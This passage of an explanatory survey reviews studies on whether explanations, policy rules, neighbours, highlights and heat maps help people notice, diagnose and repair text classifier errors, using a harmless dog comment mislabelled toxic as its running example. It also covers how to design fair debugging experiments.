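An investigator can test whether the stated reasoning affected the label by changing the reasoning. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly from task to task. If a model gives the dog comment the same label with no reasoning, with half the reasoning and with an obvious error inserted, the reasoning probably didn't produce the label.

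### What a written policy adds to a dispute

Language models can also apply a written policy in the prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested this on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, whose policy the researchers divided into 177 rules. When the prompt included the detailed rules as well as the label names and descriptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 scores rose by up to 25%. The researchers also asked the models for a short justification with excerpts from the policy.

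When a model cites a policy rule for its label, someone who disputes the label can ask whether that rule covers the post, without knowing the model's internal values. In one case, a model labelled a crude remark about Christ intolerant because it targeted Christians, while another labelled it rude because of its language. The two models were more similar in how often they cited each rule on posts where they agreed (a rank correlation of 0.82) than on posts where they disagreed (0.58).

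A rule quoted in the model's explanation is still generated text, so the model may not have relied on it. The investigator can delete the rule from the prompt and see whether the label changes. They can also add a rule, such as "Harmless remarks about animals' bodily functions are not toxic", and run the dog comment again. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges the appeal of changing a system by editing a sentence but warns that such systems are not stable enough on their own. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) also warns that models are sensitive to a prompt's structure and formatting. The investigator should therefore check that a rule has the same effect in several wordings before treating it as the reason for the label.

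*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) proposes four checks on an explanation of a hate speech classification. The explanation should state a clear conclusion, quote words that affect the label, name the protected group, and be consistent across these parts. The second check requires testing the model, but a person can do the others by reading the explanation.

Even with a good policy, people will still disagree about some decisions. Two of the Bluesky researchers compared the models' conflicting decisions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.27 on which decision was better and 0.25 on which model had cited better support from the policy. If careful readers differ that much over a rule, the rule needs clearer wording.

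## Whether explanations help people catch wrong labels

An explanation might help someone notice that "toxic" is the wrong label for the dog comment, find out that the classifier reacted to "pee", or repair the classifier. Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. Most people could notice the error without an explanation, because they only need to understand the comment. Finding the cause requires knowledge of the classifier. A repair needs its own test because it can fail even when the diagnosis is correct.

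### Noticing errors in text

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues gave 26 people one of two tasks. Half guessed someone's profession from an online biography, and the other half guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI's label and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a set of LIME scores, shown as highlighted words in the biographies. For the other eight, it was the two nearest neighbours in the training data, each with its reference label and the AI's label.

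Participants' accuracy on the biographies was 60.0% without the AI, 64.4% with highlights and 71.2% with neighbours. On income, it was 61.1%, 60.6% and 71.1% respectively. The AI was wrong in 6 of the 16 cases, and the table shows how many right answers participants gave in those cases.

| Task and explanation | Right alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, highlighted words | 17 of 39 | 9 of 39 |
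| Biographies, two neighbours | 20 of 39 | 19 of 39 |
| Income, feature scores | 14 of 39 | 7 of 39 |
| Income, two neighbours | 18 of 39 | 15 of 39 |

When the AI labelled a biography correctly, participants did about equally well with highlights (58 of 65) and neighbours (55 of 65), so the advantage of neighbours on this task came entirely from the biographies the AI labelled wrongly. Highlights may have discouraged careful reading. One participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading more, and another said the highlights made them "think less".

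Nobody in the experiment saw the AI's label without an explanation, so the label alone may have caused much of the fall from 17 to 9. The participants also had to think aloud, which may have made them study the explanations more closely than usual. The AI was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rather than a transformer, and it used word counts.

An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues on texts with two possible labels included a group that saw the AI's advice without explanations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports that feature scores made people more likely to replace a wrong answer with the AI's right one, but made no significant difference to how often people kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

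How much an explanation can help also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments with text and calculated how much explanations could in theory add to people's judgement. Two nearest neighbours or LIME highlights could add a moderate amount when people were spotting deceptive texts. Explanations could add almost nothing to judgements of sentiment, probably because people can already tell whether a review is favourable. People can also easily tell that the dog comment is harmless.

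### How similar examples expose or excuse an error

Experiments with images show that neighbours can make errors harder to notice. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), 165 people rated whether a network's labels for handwritten digits were correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. One group saw each digit's three nearest neighbours with their labels, and the other saw three unrelated labelled digits. The neighbours raised the average rating of wrong labels from 1.62 to 1.82 but had no reliable effect on the ratings of correct ones. A second experiment with 184 people found a similar rise, from 1.24 to 1.40. Both rises were small, and people still rejected the wrong labels on average. In one example, the network labelled a 6 as a 0, and its neighbours were zeros that looked like sixes, so the mistake seemed consistent with the training data.

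Casolin and colleagues had 274 people identify birds in 12 photographs, then see an AI's suggestion and answer again. The suggestion was right for seven photographs. Some participants also saw two similar training photographs, without labels.

| Explanation | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 points |
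| Feature scores | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 points |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 points |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 points |

Examples made people more willing to accept the AI's suggestion, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They were more useful than feature scores when the AI was right, but overall accuracy improved no more with examples than with no explanation. According to the paper, "high-quality example-based explanations can be deceiving". The differences were statistically clear only when the researchers pooled the two groups that saw similar photographs.

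In Chen and colleagues' results on income, neighbours seem to have helped participants when they showed that the AI also made mistakes on similar people, and misled participants otherwise. Among the cases where the AI was wrong, participants' right answers rose from 7 to 11 in the 13 where it had also mislabelled both neighbours, and fell from 11 to 4 in the other 26. The pattern was much weaker for biographies, where right answers went from 8 to 9 of 10 when the AI had mislabelled both neighbours and from 12 to 10 of 29 otherwise. These are small numbers, and the cases with two mislabelled neighbours may also have been easier.

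This warning would rarely appear with a fine-tuned transformer, because its predictions often match the labels of nearly all its training examples. An investigator can address this by also retrieving neighbours from labelled texts outside the training set and showing the classifier's predictions for them.

Whether people notice the error also depends on the neighbour's meaning. "I am going to pee on you!" obviously means something different from the dog comment, so its "toxic" label makes the error easier to see. If the neighbour were "our puppy has to pee every hour", also labelled toxic, readers might think such comments are supposed to get that label. But that neighbour would be more useful to someone looking for the cause of the error, because its own label is wrong.

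Showing people examples that are typical of the predicted label can make errors more obvious. Ford and Keane (2025) tested this in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* with 98 people and digits in Kannada, an Indian script that was meant to be unfamiliar to them. People who saw typical examples gave wrong labels an average rating of 2.49 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for people who saw ordinary nearest neighbours. Ratings of correct labels were nearly identical. People who saw typical examples were also faster, averaging 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. The two groups rated their explanations as about equally helpful, so asking only for their opinions would not have revealed the difference. The study had no group without explanations, and it is an open question whether typical toxic comments would help readers in the same way.

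Neighbours can even change how people label the item themselves. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people judged whether photographs were about baseball. One group's accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 93% once four neighbours appeared under each photograph, while accuracy stayed at about 98% in the group that never saw neighbours. The researchers chose many of the photographs because their neighbours belonged to the other category, so the effect may usually be smaller. Even so, reviewers should decide on the correct label before seeing any neighbours.

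### Finding the cause

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its mistakes. Glasgow and colleagues also asked participants to predict the classifier's answers. On the last 20 photographs, people who saw neighbours predicted 14.3 correctly on average, and people who didn't predicted 12.8. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so people who saw neighbours did only slightly better than they would have by always predicting the correct label.

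Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Some classifiers had known faults. One relied on the photographs' backgrounds, and another had been trained on wrong labels. Participants saw photographs, predicted labels and heat maps, which score the parts of an image much as word scores do for text. They then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the classifier.

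Depending on the type of heat map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a classifier without defects, 2 or 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for the one trained on wrong labels. Most participants noticed that the heat maps for the background classifier highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended it. They firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong. Since every participant saw heat maps, we can't tell from the ratings whether the maps helped.

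Heat maps may not contain the information needed to find wrong training labels. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier of birds and dogs on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Its heat maps for mislabelled training images looked much like those from a classifier that had learned the correct labels, so even a very attentive viewer would have struggled to pick out the mislabelled images.

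There is less evidence for text. Ebert and colleagues found plausible reasons for 22 of 28 puzzling toxicity errors, but nobody knew the true causes. Two other studies looked at people's attitudes. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake reviews, participants found explanations in sentences clearer and more persuasive than highlighted words. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) measured trust and perceived accuracy in a system that sorted textbook passages into computer science and history. Neither study shows that people found the causes of errors. A persuasive explanation of a wrong label may even make the error harder to catch.

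### Repairing the classifier

In the 15 repair studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed, the feedback was most often about words or training labels. Developers then changed the training data, adjusted the model's weights directly or altered how it trained. Only two studies used BERT or a related model. Four of the 15 simulated the feedback instead of asking people, including all three studies of wrong training labels. Those three show how much a repair could achieve if the feedback were correct, but they didn't test whether people would give correct feedback.

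In one study with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used the newsgroup posts in which punctuation reveals the topic. Crowd workers looked at LIME scores for ten predictions and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice. The classifier did better on new data after every round. It was a support vector machine, an older type of model, for which deleting a word removes a clearly defined input.

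*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) asks people to judge parts of the network instead of individual predictions. It makes a word cloud for each of the network's 30 final features, showing the phrases that activate it most strongly. Ten crowd workers say which label each cloud fits. If a cloud of phrases such as "love my" supports the label "negative", the developers switch that feature off and retrain the classification head. One reason for this approach is that correcting many individual predictions can make the classifier worse overall.

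*FIND* improved classifiers trained on several kinds of faulty data, but it worked better on obvious faults, such as gender bias, than on subtler ones. Its experiments used convolutional networks, which are simpler than transformers. Applying the method to BERT would require word clouds for 768 dimensions, and a single dimension can seem to represent different things in different datasets.

A language model can also do the inspecting. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model a sample of training texts without their labels and asked it to propose shortcuts, each written as a yes-or-no test in code. A program kept the patterns associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edited texts to remove each remaining pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers checked whether the classifier's probability for the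 associated label fell.

This last check matters because a classifier might not use a pattern in its training data. In language inference, examples with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis often had the label "contradiction", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on that combination. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa on six.

The researchers then used the patterns to repair the classifiers. For toxicity, they retrained only the classification head, on equal numbers of comments with and without each pattern for each label. For inference, they trained the classifier alongside a simple model whose only input was the patterns, to make the main model less likely to learn them. The table gives the best result from several repair methods, so someone who has to choose a method in advance may gain less. The toxicity measure is the accuracy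 on the lowest-scoring of 16 groups of comments, one for each combination of two labels and eight social identities.

| Classifier | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Inference, HANS | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| RoBERTa | Inference, HANS | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| BERT | Toxicity, worst group | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa | Toxicity, worst group | 55.7% | 72.1% |

The repair lowered BERT's average accuracy on toxicity from 92.6% to 91.0%. No people took part as inspectors, so the results don't show whether people would find the same shortcuts or benefit from seeing them. The method can also miss shortcuts that are rare or hard to express in code. For example, a test for the word "pee" is easy to write, but the word may be too rare in a sample of 5,000 comments to pass the statistical checks. A test for a childish tone would be hard to write.

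### Designing a fair comparison

To check whether participants have identified the right cause, researchers need a classifier with a known fault. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, suggest planting one that looks natural. They removed every negative sentence containing "movie" from the SST-2 training data, so that the word appeared only in positive sentences, and fine-tuned BERT on the rest. The resulting classifier correctly labelled only 47.5% of the test sentences containing "movie", which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. An invented token would be easier to plant, but participants might spot it just by reading the texts.

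Participants should also see a realistic selection of texts. Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained "movie", so a random sample of 20 would have at most about an even chance of including one. If participants see only affected sentences, they skip the hardest part of the search, and the explanations look more useful than they are.

Some participants should inspect a sound classifier, because otherwise someone who calls every classifier faulty would get a perfect score. *DEXTER* (2025) used this design for reports on image classifiers, with one version trained to have a gender bias and one without. A separate group should see the texts and predicted labels but no explanations. Another could see randomly highlighted words, as in one of the experiments that *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed. If random highlights help as much as actual word scores, the benefit doesn't come from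 the scores.

Testing every explanation on people would be expensive. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on the same information participants would see. If the model can't learn to distinguish faulty classifiers from sound ones, the explanations probably contain too little information to be worth testing on people. In the paper's experiments, large differences between explanations in the simulation matched large differences in people's performance. A good result in the simulation doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help people, because they may misread it or trust it too much.

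The experiment should also measure time. Reading five neighbours takes longer than glancing at highlighted words, and a participant without explanations could use that time to read more texts or edit a few. A fair comparison would give every group the same number of minutes and record whether each participant names the planted fault, how long they take, and how often they blame something else.
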